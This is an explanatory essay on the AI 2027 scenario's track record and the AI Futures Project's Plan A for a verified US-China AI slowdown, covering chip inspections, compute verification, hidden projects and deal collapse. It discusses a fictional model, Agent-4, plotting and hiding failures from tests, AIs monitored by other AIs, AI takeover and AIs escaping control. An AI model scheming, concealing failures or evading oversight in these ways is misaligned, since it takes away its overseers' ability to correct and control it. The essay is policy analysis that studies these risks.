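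In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to 70–90% of the story's pace. It also dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, which may explain part of the rise. In the story, the fork comes 30 months after publication. At 65% of the story's pace, it would come after 46 months, in February 2029, and at 70–90%, between January and November 2028.

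Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that one important part of the *AI 2027* story was arriving early. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. According to the update, this implies that AI is speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which is five months ahead of the scenario. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

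The new estimate doesn't contradict the grading, because revenue and benchmark scores can run late while AI's contribution to research runs early. But the estimate is much less certain than a headline figure suggests. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3. One calculation, 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74, roughly reproduces the authors' figure, and it gives 1.2 at the bottom of METR's range and 2.4 at the top. The estimate also relies on one company and on a guess about causes.

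The authors now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This is roughly an AI that a company would rather have than a team of the best human researchers. In the story, Agent-4 has reached at least that level, so something like the fork could happen close to its original date. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months, and that many people are sceptical.

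Forecasts have shifted by years within months. In January 2026 the Croatian news site tportal, in *AI apokalipsa se odgađa*, relayed a *Guardian* report that the authors expected fully autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in about 2034. By August, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. By November they all expected the harder milestone of a superhuman researcher in 2027. Officials would have had to rewrite a plan to be ready by a certain year each time the forecasts changed, but not a plan triggered by what a model does.

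### Why the record says little about the fork

The two endings of AI 2027 share every event before October 2027. A real event that matches this shared part of the story is therefore equally good evidence for either ending and doesn't change the odds between them. Even if the forecast had been perfect so far, its accuracy would not help predict how the committee votes.

Accurate forecasts for 2025 and 2026 would tell us only a little more about whether there will be a fork at all. AI 2027 bases those forecasts largely on trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores, and says that events become much less predictable once AI speeds up its own development. It treats as plausible that progress in 2027 would be up to five times slower or faster than in the story. The fork also depends on a model's goals, the quality of the evidence about them and the fears of ten people, none of which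 can be predicted from revenue or benchmark scores.

The predictions more directly relevant to the fork have been rather inaccurate. The story put OpenBrain's competitors three to nine months behind it at the end of 2025, but AI Futures Project found that the leading American companies were within two months of each other. Max Harms of MIRI had criticised the story in its first weeks for having a single leader. The group had replied that most industries have one, and that in an intelligence explosion even a small lead in time would mean a large gap in ability. That may still be right, but a company with a two-month lead has less time to carry out the slowdown ending than OpenBrain has.

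AI 2027 also has the Chinese government merging its AI companies' research into one project by mid-2026, but in August the authors concluded that this had probably not happened. The scenario was closer on the technical gap. It put the best Chinese models about six months behind at that point, and one analysis put the real gap at about four months.

The AI 2027 team called their forecast of public attention to AI their biggest error. The survey they had chosen as a measure showed no increase, although they thought AI had become more prominent and wondered whether they had picked the wrong survey. Public pressure is one of the two reasons the committee votes to slow down in the slowdown ending, so that vote would be less likely if the public didn't consider AI one of its main concerns.

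The researcher Jan Kulveit bet the authors $800 to $100 that, as of April 2028, *AI 2027* will have been less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario. At those odds, the authors come out ahead on average if they have more than a one in nine chance of winning. The bet covers more of the difficult part of the story than the grading so far does, because it extends through the fork and roughly the first six months of each ending.

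### Who read it, and what they took from it

Almost a million people visited the scenario's website in its first few weeks. In a 2025 interview, Vice President JD Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat, who had earlier had Kokotajlo on his podcast, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI forecasts, writes more cautiously in *The "AI 2027" Scenario* that Vance "claims to have read it". Marcus also finds the story undeniably vivid and compares some of it to a thriller.

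Readers of AI 2027 may have learned the wrong lesson. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, which appeared on the forum LessWrong, argues that people generally take the story as a recommendation, whatever its authors intended, and as a warning about competition with China more than about unsafe AI. It cites the Vance interview as an example. According to tportal, Vance referred to the scenario while talking about the AI race between the United States and China.

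The text partly supports this reading. In the slowdown ending, racing China works out well for America, which ends up leading a world government, and for the Vice President, who wins the election. An official in Washington could easily see this as a route to success. Much of the luck it requires is described in the technical detail and the notes, which a busy official is least likely to read.

The authors have answered in print that the story is a forecast and that they don't endorse many of the choices in either ending. In the race ending, racing also leads to the deaths of almost everyone. In a discussion of another critique, *AGI probably not 2027*, a commenter adds that people are mistaken to think the story shows competent government, even in the slowdown ending. These points are all true, but they are about what the authors meant, and the worry is about how the story affects people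 who read it quickly. There is hardly any evidence of that effect beyond one politician's remark, and the politician had presumably already heard about competition with China.

Turner and Kokotajlo gave a better answer, though they didn't present it as one. They use "beat China" as an example of a goal that proves too vague when somebody tries to write the story. They quote the writer Gwern, who asks whether a country with a one-year lead in AI would sabotage its rival, threaten it, sell it the technology, or simply enjoy the economic growth until the rival catches up. Someone who wants to win the race has to choose one of these and write down how the other side responds. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues were calling for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, a position that is much harder to misunderstand.

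## What do the scenario's authors recommend instead?

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, published on 9 July 2026, the AI Futures Project recommends that the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown that would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, with nearly all AI research done in public. Its earlier recommendations were much more modest, mostly that companies disclose more. Those measures would have helped outsiders learn about a model like Agent-4 sooner but wouldn't have given anyone the power to stop it.

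### Before Plan A

At the fork, *AI 2027* links to an op-ed that gives a first idea of what its authors would actually recommend. Kokotajlo wrote the op-ed, *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development*, for *Time* in October 2024 with Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI in the Trump White House. They wanted companies to reveal what their unreleased models can do, publish the goals and rules they train models to follow, and publish their safety cases. They also wanted legal protection for whistleblowers.

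Under the op-ed's rules, OpenBrain would have had to announce Agent-4's abilities in September 2027, a month before the leak, and its worried researchers could have gone to the authorities without breaking the law.

Kokotajlo went further in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published in April 2025. (AGI is AI with general human-level abilities.) He had once thought openness was harmful because it would intensify the race, but he changed his mind. A secret project like OpenBrain's leaves the alignment problem to the few experts who happen to work there, and it lets a few leaders secretly choose the goals of very powerful AIs.

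*What you can do about AI 2027* (2025) was for individual readers who wanted to help. In December 2025 the group published *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, which was aimed at the federal government. In a July 2026 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo listed first steps that include tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and building up the government's own expertise in AI. He also suggested limiting the share of computing power that companies use for research, for example to 20%, with the other 80% serving customers.

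All of these steps could be worth taking without a treaty. But even if OpenBrain had told the public everything about Agent-4, a Chinese rival would still have been two months behind.

### A deal in 2029

Plan A is also a scenario. The AI Futures Project recommends the policies that governments adopt in it and tries to predict what would follow from them. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing but isn't listed as an author this time, explains the method in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten. In the scenario, America makes only good choices, while every other country behaves as it naturally would, which includes trying to thwart America when that serves its interests.

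In this story, the US government concludes after several alarming developments in the late 2020s that it can't control AI while the race continues. The President proposes that the US and China regulate AI together. China accepts, partly because it has similar fears and partly because it is losing the race and would gain from a tie. After the deal in 2029, for about six months they ban all AI research that needs large amounts of computing power, then let it resume under new rules.

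Within a year or two, most other countries with major AI programmes or parts of the chip supply chain join what becomes the Consortium. Each country regulates its own companies, rather than the Consortium acting as a world regulator, and the other members can check what those companies are doing.

Kokotajlo describes four principles behind the deal. Governments would prohibit an intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve AI faster and faster. Companies would do their research in public. More companies and countries would get to catch up with the leaders. If the deal failed, both sides would lose the computing power they had added since it began. He considers the ban on an intelligence explosion the most important, followed by public research, and expects much of the catching up to result from these two.

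The resulting decade would hardly feel slow:

- **2030:** AI research would have been fully automated by now without the deal.
- **2032–33:** The economy grows by about 85% a year.
- **Mid-2030s:** AIs match top human experts in essentially every profession, and governments stop them from becoming more capable.
- **2036–37:** Only 8% of Americans still have paid jobs. Most people live well on a citizens' dividend, a payment from the proceeds of growth.
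- **2040:** Superintelligence arrives.

### How would each side check the other?

Neither country can safely slow down if the other might be racing in secret. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* lists four ways to check: rely on intelligence agencies, switch off chips, build monitoring into chips, or use AI to detect lies. Plan A draws on these to different degrees but relies mainly on inspectors and the monitoring devices they attach to datacentres from outside.

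Intelligence agencies can probably find large datacentres without the other side's permission, since some use as much electricity as a power plant produces. It is much harder for them to learn what the chips inside are doing, because a datacentre that serves customers can look just like one that trains a new model.

Switching off chips is the easiest measure to verify, since a datacentre that is off uses hardly any power. It is also the most disruptive, because it stops useful work along with dangerous research. The six-month ban in 2029 is a milder version that lets customers keep using existing models. According to a supplement to the plan, the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, governments could enforce such a ban through declarations of computing power and physical inspections, without looking at each other's algorithms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025)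 proposes that inspectors visit datacentres, count the chips and install cameras to check that no chips are removed. This work would be simple and could start immediately if governments let the inspectors in.

The same report considers chips that can prove their location remotely, which would reduce the need for visits. But the monitoring is only as trustworthy as the chip's maker. China would have good reason to worry about a back door in a chip designed by Nvidia, an American company, and Americans would have the same worry about Huawei.

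A reliable AI lie detector would let each government question the officials who would have to know about a hidden project. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* lists lie detectors and audits that protect private information among possible "AI Silver Bullet" technologies. Kokotajlo recognises that rulers might use lie detectors on everyone except themselves. He still opposes a ban, because a government could build them in secret. He would prefer that many independent companies make them, so that voters could ask politicians to be tested. Nobody has a detector that two hostile governments would both trust, so the 2029 deal has to work without one.

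The procedure in Plan A has four steps:

1. The two governments take joint control of new chips. Few companies can design advanced AI chips and few factories can make them, so inspectors can check that they sell only to licensed customers.
2. They locate the existing chips. Most are in huge datacentres, and customer records lead to most of the others. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would account for 98.5% of them.
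3. They move these chips to licensed sites that the other country's auditors can inspect.
4. They monitor what the chips do, and keep those that serve customers apart from those used for research.

The last step is technically the hardest, because the same chips can run a finished model or train a new one. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes one way to tell the difference. Network taps copy the data travelling between computers, and the operator commits to a record of what it ran, which it can't change later. Inspectors then choose random samples and check them in an isolated facility, for example by rerunning the computation to see whether an approved model gives the same output.

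The inspectors wouldn't have to repeat much of the work. If they check one computation in a thousand, and a secret training run needs 5,000 forbidden ones, the chance that they miss all of them is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. This assumes that they choose samples unpredictably and recognise any forbidden computation they check.

Plan A would also remove the fast connections between racks of chips. Training a large model usually requires racks to exchange enormous updates, while answering customers mostly requires sending text. At 10 megabytes per second, it would take about 28 hours to send a full update for a model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each. Removing the fast connections would slow secret training but might not prevent it, because researchers are developing training methods that exchange much less data.

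Kokotajlo estimates that the monitoring hardware would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new datacentre, which is very little for an industry of this size. Time is a bigger problem, since Alexander says the technology would take one or two years to get ready. A government that waited for the deal before starting this work would have to extend the six-month ban or let research resume without proper monitoring.

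### Chips that stay hidden

The inspectors would miss about 1.5% of the chips. If the speed of research were proportional to the number of chips, a country secretly using that 1.5% would need 67 years to do the research that all its chips could do in one. But the published research would help it a good deal. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group calculates that such a project would need somewhat more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

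That leaves little room for error, because the deal begins in 2029 and superintelligence arrives 11 years later. The group acknowledges in *Additional research for Plan A* that its members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain quite uncertain. If the true figure were six years, a cheating country could win the race while everyone else kept to the deal. Governments would then have to find more of the hidden chips or plan for a shorter slowdown.

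### Research that everyone can see

In Plan A, datacentres that serve customers work much as they do today, and most chatbot conversations stay private. Research datacentres are open to public scrutiny. Several companies keep their computers on the same campus, where American and Chinese auditors make sure that each company logs what it does. Anyone can request information from most of these logs and buy computing time to run experiments on the latest models, including unfinished ones.

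Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders can check their work. Some training data and settings would also stay secret.

The plan limits the information leaving a research datacentre to about one megabyte per second to keep anyone from smuggling out the weights. People would bid for a share of this connection, and a public database would keep a copy of everything sent. The limit alone isn't much protection, because a model with a trillion one-byte parameters could be sent in less than 12 days. Security therefore depends mostly on keeping people away from the weights and noticing if someone hides pieces of them in innocent-looking reports.

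Openness would also weaken the incentive that produced Agent-4. If OpenBrain had to publish its methods, rivals could copy neuralese at once, so OpenBrain would gain much less by using it. It could also see that no rival was secretly developing neuralese, and would have less reason to fear falling behind. The group expects public research and a slower pace to let dozens of companies around the world catch up. Hiding a secret loyalty in a model would become much harder, since the records would show how the company had trained it.

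The transparency supplement compares this arrangement with two more secretive ones. In the first, auditors work inside the research sites and publish partly redacted reports, and researchers can come and go. In the second, researchers and auditors have to stay on site and can't communicate with anyone outside. The authors guess that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects under full openness, 47% with redacted reports, and 14% with everyone confined.

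These are rough guesses, and the authors say they aren't security experts. If the guesses are about right, full openness adds only 20 percentage points to what redacted reports would leak anyway. The authors accept this because they worry more about bad regulation than about secret projects.

### When may AIs become more capable?

Companies can look for new algorithms, but they have to publish them. The Consortium then decides which are too dangerous to use, according to *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, an essay from Forethought. The Consortium also tries to make most of the improvement in AI come from larger training runs instead of better algorithms. That makes the pace easier to control, because inspectors can count chips but can't erase knowledge of an algorithm. Governments agree on which capabilities to allow and when, and experts everywhere can criticise the safety case for each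 new step.

In the mid-2030s the Consortium stops at AIs that are about as good as top human experts but cheaper and faster. Before that, companies learn to control models they don't fully trust by having independently trained AIs monitor one another while testers try to defeat the monitoring. The companies then use better training methods and tools for looking inside models to produce expert-level AIs that are honest and cooperative. A huge number of these AIs work on alignment, and the Consortium allows superintelligence only if that work succeeds.

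Kokotajlo would extend the pause if alignment were going badly, and might shorten it if the evidence were good and the next government planned to abandon the deal. The group's modelling suggested that the best length was close to ten years.

He no longer seems to believe much in a quick fix like the one in the slowdown ending. "You think you can do all this in three months?" he asked the podcast's host. He argues that developers will probably have to stop and redo some training runs several times, and that ordinary tests won't reveal the failures a model hides. He doubts that even ten years would be enough for humans working alone, but he thinks a few years might be enough with a billion trustworthy AIs thinking a hundred times faster than people.

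Plan A therefore still depends on AIs doing much of the work of aligning their successors, which is one of the weakest parts of the slowdown ending. But under Plan A, people have several years to examine the first AIs they trust with this work, and thousands of outside experts can help, whereas OpenBrain has a few months and a few hundred researchers.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

The deal would make a later race more dangerous because the world would keep adding chips during the deal. Kokotajlo thinks countries returning to the race might have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as they would have had without a deal. Plan A therefore includes mutually assured compute destruction. If the deal breaks down, each side destroys the chips the other has added since the deal began, and both return to roughly what they had in 2029.

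One way to do this is to give each country a kill switch for the other's new datacentres. Another is to build them where the rival can easily reach them. The United States would put its new datacentres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would put its in Canada, next to the United States. Either country could then destroy the other's chips without bloodshed or an attack on the rival's homeland, which should make a wider war less likely.

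Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had proposed a related form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A country that makes an aggressive bid for control of AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. This needs no treaty, but the rivals have to decide for themselves when a project has gone too far, and they may have to attack something on the other country's soil. In Plan A, the two sides agree beforehand on what they may destroy and how. The threat also grows over time, because each year more of both economies depends on the new chips.

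### How it differs from the slowdown ending

| | Slowdown ending | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| When do they choose? | October 2027, when Agent-4 is already running | 2029, about a year before AI research would have been fully automated |
| Who chooses? | Ten company leaders and officials, by 6–4 | The American and Chinese governments; other countries join later |
| What triggers the choice? | Suspicious test results, a leaked memo and public anger | Several alarming developments that convince the US government it can't control AI while racing |
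| How much time does it buy? | About five months: Safer-4 arrives in April 2028, while Agent-5 arrives in November 2027 in the race ending | Ten years |
| Who holds power? | A committee of 10 to 20 people | Dozens of companies in several countries, under their own governments |
| What does China do? | It races, its own AI betrays it, and its government falls in 2030 | It signs the deal, inspects American datacentres, catches up on algorithms and accepts having less computing power |

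In Plan A, leaders act earlier than in *AI 2027*, before a model like Agent-4 exists, so nobody has to prove that such a model is plotting. But they also have to act without a suspect model as evidence, and in *AI 2027* the White House didn't set up a committee until a leak about such a model prompted it to.

Kokotajlo has since changed his mind about the order, and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese developers build largely on American progress, so slowing America would slow China too. If he is right, a government could start before it had a treaty, but it would still have to watch for the point at which China began to lead.

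### Is it safe to publish everything?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, mostly supports full openness. In Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, she describes how hard it was to study the risk of losing control of AI at companies that weren't required to be open. METR had to justify each request for information in advance, so it could ask about specific worries but not for a detailed description of how a company trained its models. The companies could also redact their answers. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss everything it had learned. For three weeks during one exercise, an employee couldn't tell his own manager how it was going.

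Such questions might miss findings like the strange result of the noise test on Agent-4, which hardly anyone would have thought to ask about beforehand. If OpenBrain had done its research in public, outsiders could have noticed the result themselves.

Cotra also acknowledges that the companies would lose extremely valuable trade secrets and that America would give up much of its lead over China. She expects the world to settle for outside auditors and more limited access, which she thinks could still achieve a lot.

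In reply to the second point, Kokotajlo says America would give up its lead in algorithms but not in computing power. The deal would lock in some of America's computing lead, and the published algorithms would give China a reason to sign. Americans who think this concedes too much could ask for more in return. But Cotra expects Plan A's limits on computing power would probably shrink the computing lead too, so America might lose more than Kokotajlo suggests.

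The transparency supplement also raises the problem of "safety theater", in which a company that has to publish everything might avoid tests that could embarrass it. Outsiders could run many of those tests by buying time on the same computers, though someone would have to pay them to run them.

Terrorists might also learn from the published research. They wouldn't have the weights, so they couldn't retrain a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and very few could afford the chips to train a leading model from scratch. Kokotajlo admits his answer to terrorism is the least satisfying part of the plan. It relies on these refusals and on a large effort to strengthen the world's defences, especially against engineered diseases.

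### What if the two sides see the same thing and disagree?

The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* welcomes the greater openness but argues that Plan A "really contains only half of a deal". The plan explains in detail how governments would see what everyone's chips were doing, but not how they would decide what to do about it. For example, American and Chinese experts might read the same safety case and disagree about whether to allow the next model.

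Kokotajlo concedes that the group skipped over how the negotiations would go and how much power each country would get. He imagines something like the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, with hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact. They would work out rules as problems came up instead of trying to settle everything in one treaty.

Such a deal would probably work that way on most days. But the wartime allies were fighting a common enemy, whereas here each country might benefit from a rule that held back the other's companies. I think the objection shows only that the deal needs a default outcome for when the two sides can't agree.

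The plan could, for instance, prohibit a new level of capability until both governments approve it. Either government could then block progress indefinitely, but wrongly delaying a model does less harm than wrongly approving one.

### What would ten years of delay cost?

People who favour faster development object that delay also harms people. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives." A reader of Astral Codex Ten argued similarly that the slowdown in Plan A would hold back useful inventions and weaken the best answer to problems such as falling birth rates and slow productivity growth.

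The disagreement depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk of human extinction. About 60 million people die each year, so if superintelligence prevented every death from the day it arrived, about 600 million people would die during a ten-year delay. There are about 8 billion people, so the delay would save more lives than were lost if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 7.5 percentage points (600 million divided by 8 billion). This rough calculation counts only people alive today.

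Kokotajlo thinks AIs would more likely than not turn on humans under current conditions, and he puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15%. If those two outcomes are roughly comparable, the plan reduces the risk by at least 35 points, far more than the 7.5 points it needs to. Someone who puts the risk without a deal at 5% would reject the plan, because no delay could reduce a 5% risk by 7.5 points.

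The real threshold should be lower, since even a superintelligence wouldn't prevent every death at once. Plan A also allows expert-level AIs by the mid-2030s, and they could do much of the medical research. If the delay led to half as many deaths, it would have to reduce the risk by only 3.75 percentage points.

Another reader replied that takeover isn't the only danger, because ordinary competition could leave most people with little influence, or a few people with nearly all of it, even if AIs stayed obedient. The same reader wished the authors had thought more about a world in which AI's ability to improve itself stalls. Then a ban on intelligence explosions would do little harm because there would be nothing to ban, but companies would still have given up their secrets and countries would have put their new datacentres within a rival's reach.

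Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours, raised the opposite objection, suggesting that Plan A is still extremely fast for the people who have to live through it. Kokotajlo agreed and said he would welcome a more cautious plan if governments could manage it. He compares Plan A to playing Russian roulette with everyone, but recommends it because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

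## What happens under the authors' plan if its US–China deal fails?

The outcome depends on how the deal fails. If a country openly withdraws, each side destroys the chips the other has added. If a country cheats in secret, the authors expect it to progress too slowly to reach superintelligence before 2040. If alignment research stalls, governments can extend the pause. The plan is weaker if governments keep the deal on paper but gradually stop enforcing it. If the United States and China never reach a deal, that leaves options the authors consider much worse, including a late slowdown by one country, much like the one in *AI 2027*.

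### No deal

This is by far the most likely failure. The authors put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at only 5–20%, according to 80,000 Hours. In their scenario, the president elected in 2028 has five options.

| Plan | What the United States does | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees with China on a long, verified slowdown | Both governments accept inspections and public research |
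| S ("shut it all down") | Agrees with China to stop developing more advanced AI | The shutdown lasts until the world is better prepared |
| B | Slows down slightly and sabotages Chinese AI | Sabotage buys enough time and doesn't start a war |
| C ("burn the lead") | Slows down by at most a few months, so that it still beats China | A few months are enough to make AI safe |
| D ("do nothing" or "default") | Lets its companies race | Companies can work out how to control superintelligence as they go |

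Plans A and S need China's agreement. Kokotajlo describes B, C and D as plans that a president could choose from the start or fall back on after negotiations fail. The authors wrote a short scenario for each, and in all three the talks fail because the United States won't let China verify American compliance, an obstacle that an American president could remove.

China might still refuse. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that a deal could make ordinary Chinese people much richer while reducing the power of Xi Jinping and his inner circle, who would decide whether to sign it. The reader complained that the authors distinguish between the president, Congress and the companies in America but treat China as a single actor. Someone replied that Chinese leaders would otherwise lose the race, and would then be more likely to lose power or even be killed. This is a good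 reason to sign only for leaders who already believe that superintelligence is close, and the person who gave it conceded that China's leaders seem to see AI as just another important economic and military technology.

If there is no deal, the authors' other work points towards something like Plan C. Their supplement on how to align advanced AI assumes that developers have only Plan C's short lead. Kokotajlo's newer preference for regulating American companies first would fit Plan C too. If he is right that such regulation would also slow China, the United States could slow down for longer than Plan C assumes without losing its lead.

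Both endings of *AI 2027* are therefore still among the options. The race ending is Plan D. The slowdown ending starts as Plan C, when OpenBrain uses its lead to replace Agent-4, and moves towards Plan B in December, when American cyberattacks slow DeepCent. A president who chose Plan C in 2029 could act at an earlier stage than the Oversight Committee did, before AIs had taken over all AI research. But Kokotajlo expects Plan C, the most likely backup, to fail, because he says its safeguards can't take more than a few months and he thinks that probably isn't enough time to solve alignment.

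That makes improving the backup very important. Take Kokotajlo's estimate of a 15% chance of catastrophe under Plan A, and suppose that the risk without a deal is 50% and that Plan A has a 10% chance of happening. The overall risk is then

0.1 × 15% + 0.9 × 50% = 46.5%,

and 45 of those points come from the cases without a deal. Doubling the chance of a deal to 20% would reduce the overall risk by 3.5 points. Making the no-deal cases slightly safer, with a risk of 45% instead of 50%, would reduce it by 4.5 points. Governments and companies should of course try to do both, but they can start on the second without waiting for China. Agreeing on what would trigger a halt, for example, or practising work without the newest model, would be useful under any of these plans.

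### A country withdraws

In *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander calls the collapse of the deal the biggest risk of going too slowly. He gives two precedents from arms control. START and New START limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but the two countries fell out over Ukraine, Russia suspended New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Alexander concludes that governments should plan to finish what they need the deal for within a decade or two.

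For instance, if the deal had a 3% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 74% chance of lasting ten years (0.97¹⁰) but a 22% chance of lasting fifty. This cumulative risk is also the authors' main worry about Plan S, which might have to last much longer than Plan A.

If a country openly withdraws from the deal, the plan's response is mutually assured compute destruction. This is the plan's clearest fallback, but it would return only the number of chips to its 2029 level. By then, the companies would have published years of research, and dozens of them might have caught up with the leaders. One reader worried that after a collapse many laboratories could build superintelligence, when only one or two could before the deal.

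Better algorithms could also undo much of the effect of destroying the chips. Suppose algorithms become 1.5 times as efficient each year and the deal collapses after six years. Each remaining chip could then do the work that about 11 chips did in 2029 (1.5⁶). That is roughly the low end of the ten- to hundredfold increase in computing power that the destruction is meant to undo. The plan favors larger training runs over better algorithms, which should limit this problem.

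Researchers would have several years of public work on alignment to build on. But the president would have to choose among Plans B, C and D again, with more competitors than before and probably worse relations with China.

### A country cheats in secret

The authors estimate the size of a secret project from the number of chips that inspectors would fail to trace. They then use a model of AI progress to estimate how fast the project could advance with those chips and published research.

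In the example they discuss in the comments on their announcement, a Chinese project has computing power equal to about 500,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The world has the equivalent of about 200 million at the start of 2029, and uses about half of them for AI research. The project therefore has

500,000 / 100,000,000 = 0.5%

of the computing power that goes into research, or one part in 200. This seems compatible with Alexander's figure of 1.5% of a country's chips staying hidden. If 500,000 is 1.5% of China's total, China has about 33 million, a sixth of the world's.

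A reader calculated from the scenario that the deal stops the leaders about a year before superintelligence, and that the secret project reaches it in about 2044. The reader couldn't see why a year's work should take so long. The authors replied that computing power is one of the main factors in the speed of progress, and that a secret project would have very little of it.

If research speed were proportional to computing power, one year's work would take the project 200 years. If speed rose with the square root of computing power, it would take about 14 years (√200), which happens to match 2044. But this second calculation leaves out help from published research. If published research did half of the remaining work, the project would need only seven years and could finish in 2037, before everyone else. The authors' model includes such help, so it can give a date as late as 2044 only if computing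 power matters more than the square root implies or more than a year's work remains. A modest change in these assumptions could decide whether cheating is worthwhile. The numbers may also change, as the authors were still correcting the scenario and its supplements in September, according to Timewell's *AI 2040 Forecast Explained*.

A cheater would also have to stay hidden all that time. The authors think other countries would very likely detect a project of this size. They expect that by 2040, lie detectors and better monitoring will make everyone very confident that none exists. But one author thinks there is only about a two-thirds chance that such lie detectors would exist in a world that pauses AI at the level of top human experts.

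A side that discovered a secret datacentre would still have to stop it. The kill switches are in licensed datacentres, and destroying those would leave the cheater's hidden chips as a larger share of the remaining chips. Stopping the hidden chips would take pressure, sabotage or an attack. A plan for dealing with secret cheating should therefore cover the period between the discovery and the end of the deal, because a cheater that expected the deal to end anyway might speed up.

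Another danger is that somebody finds an algorithm so efficient that it needs hardly any chips. One reader thinks researchers will probably discover and publish one, and would prefer to restrict who may learn about advanced AI research. The authors reply that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge risks, though they are open to tougher rules with enough political support. A commenter on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger thezvi's round-up of responses, answers that such sudden breakthroughs seem to be rare. Even so, one is more likely over a decade in which anyone can read the latest research than in any single year. Alexander accepts that a deal between countries that don't trust each other becomes impossible once people can train dangerous AI on a university's computers. Chip inspections would then do little, so the authors rely on finishing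 before this happens.

### Nobody quite enforces the rules

One of the most convincing objections in the comments describes a deal that stays in force only nominally. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a method that makes its chatbot smoother to use. Academics suspect that the method also makes the model smarter, but the American regulator has only 200 employees, who are busy with complaints about bias, persuasion and the effect of an ocean datacentre on fish. By the time the regulator raises the matter with India, companies in Europe and America have copied the method. A month later, tests suggest that it may make models more inclined to scheme. To enforce the deal, the president would have to threaten other leaders over a slightly worse test score while also dealing with a war and other problems.

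The commenter doubts that such rules could slow algorithmic progress by more than half. If superintelligence were one year away and the whole field worked at half speed, the deal would add one year instead of ten. The commenter finds it much easier to imagine governments controlling chips and factories, because these are physical objects.

Public research was partly meant to help here by making new algorithms less profitable. But another commenter says that Romeo Dean, one of the authors, agreed on a podcast that slowing algorithmic progress would depend mostly on regulation. Mutually assured compute destruction would not help, because no president would blow up datacentres over a vague paper. The deal would need smaller penalties that regulators could apply quickly, such as cutting a company's research computing until it explained its method.

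### Alignment takes longer than expected

Under the authors' plan, if developers can't safely control AIs as good as top human experts, the Consortium would pause at a lower level of capability where they can. If control works but alignment takes longer than expected, the world would stay at the expert level for more years. 80,000 Hours reports that the pause could continue indefinitely. Astral Codex Ten describes preparations to bargain with AIs that escape or come close to escaping, instead of treating them purely as enemies.

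These are much better answers than anything in the slowdown ending. But a longer pause makes the other failures more likely. If the deal has a 3% risk of collapse each year, its chance of surviving is 74% over ten years and 54% over twenty. If a secret project could finish in 2044, governments would have only about four years to spare after 2040, unless they had found the project or were sure it didn't exist.

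The authors hope to remove this time pressure before anyone builds superintelligence. Once people are very sure that the expert-level AIs are aligned, around 2040 in the scenario, governments would give those AIs the final say over a few vital matters, such as whether to launch nuclear weapons. Humans would still make policy, but no leader could stage a coup or start a nuclear war. The AIs could then take until 2100 to align a superintelligence, if necessary. This handover depends on aligning the expert-level AIs first, so it wouldn't help if the research stalled before then. Giving the AIs this authority early to escape the deadline would repeat OpenBrain's mistake with Agent-5.

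The authors say Plan S "might even be better than Plan A" if alignment looked likely to take many decades. One reader proposed a stronger version in which governments destroy many of the existing chips, the factories and the machines that make them. The reader estimated that rebuilding all this and retraining leading AIs would take 10 to 20 years, which would give governments time to make a new deal if the first one collapsed. An author replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain a bigger advantage over a world that had given up advanced computing. Another reader noted that a shutdown that let chips keep improving could do harm, because AI would advance much faster when the shutdown ended.

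### Is Plan A a fairy tale?

The news site Semafor compared the plan to a fairy tale. The first reaction of Marius Hobbhahn, who researches scheming by AI models, was that too many unlikely things had to go right. The plan requires both governments to take superintelligence seriously before they have conclusive evidence that it is dangerous. They also have to let each other's inspectors into their most valuable datacentres, make companies publish their trade secrets, and put new datacentres where a rival can destroy them. The deal then has to last about a decade, and the alignment research has to succeed.

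In Plan A, the authors also assume that America makes only good choices, whereas *AI 2027* is largely about what happens when American leaders choose badly under pressure. A deal signed in 2029 would have to survive the presidential elections of 2032 and 2036. If each election had an 80% chance of producing a president who kept the deal, the deal would have only a 64% chance of surviving both.

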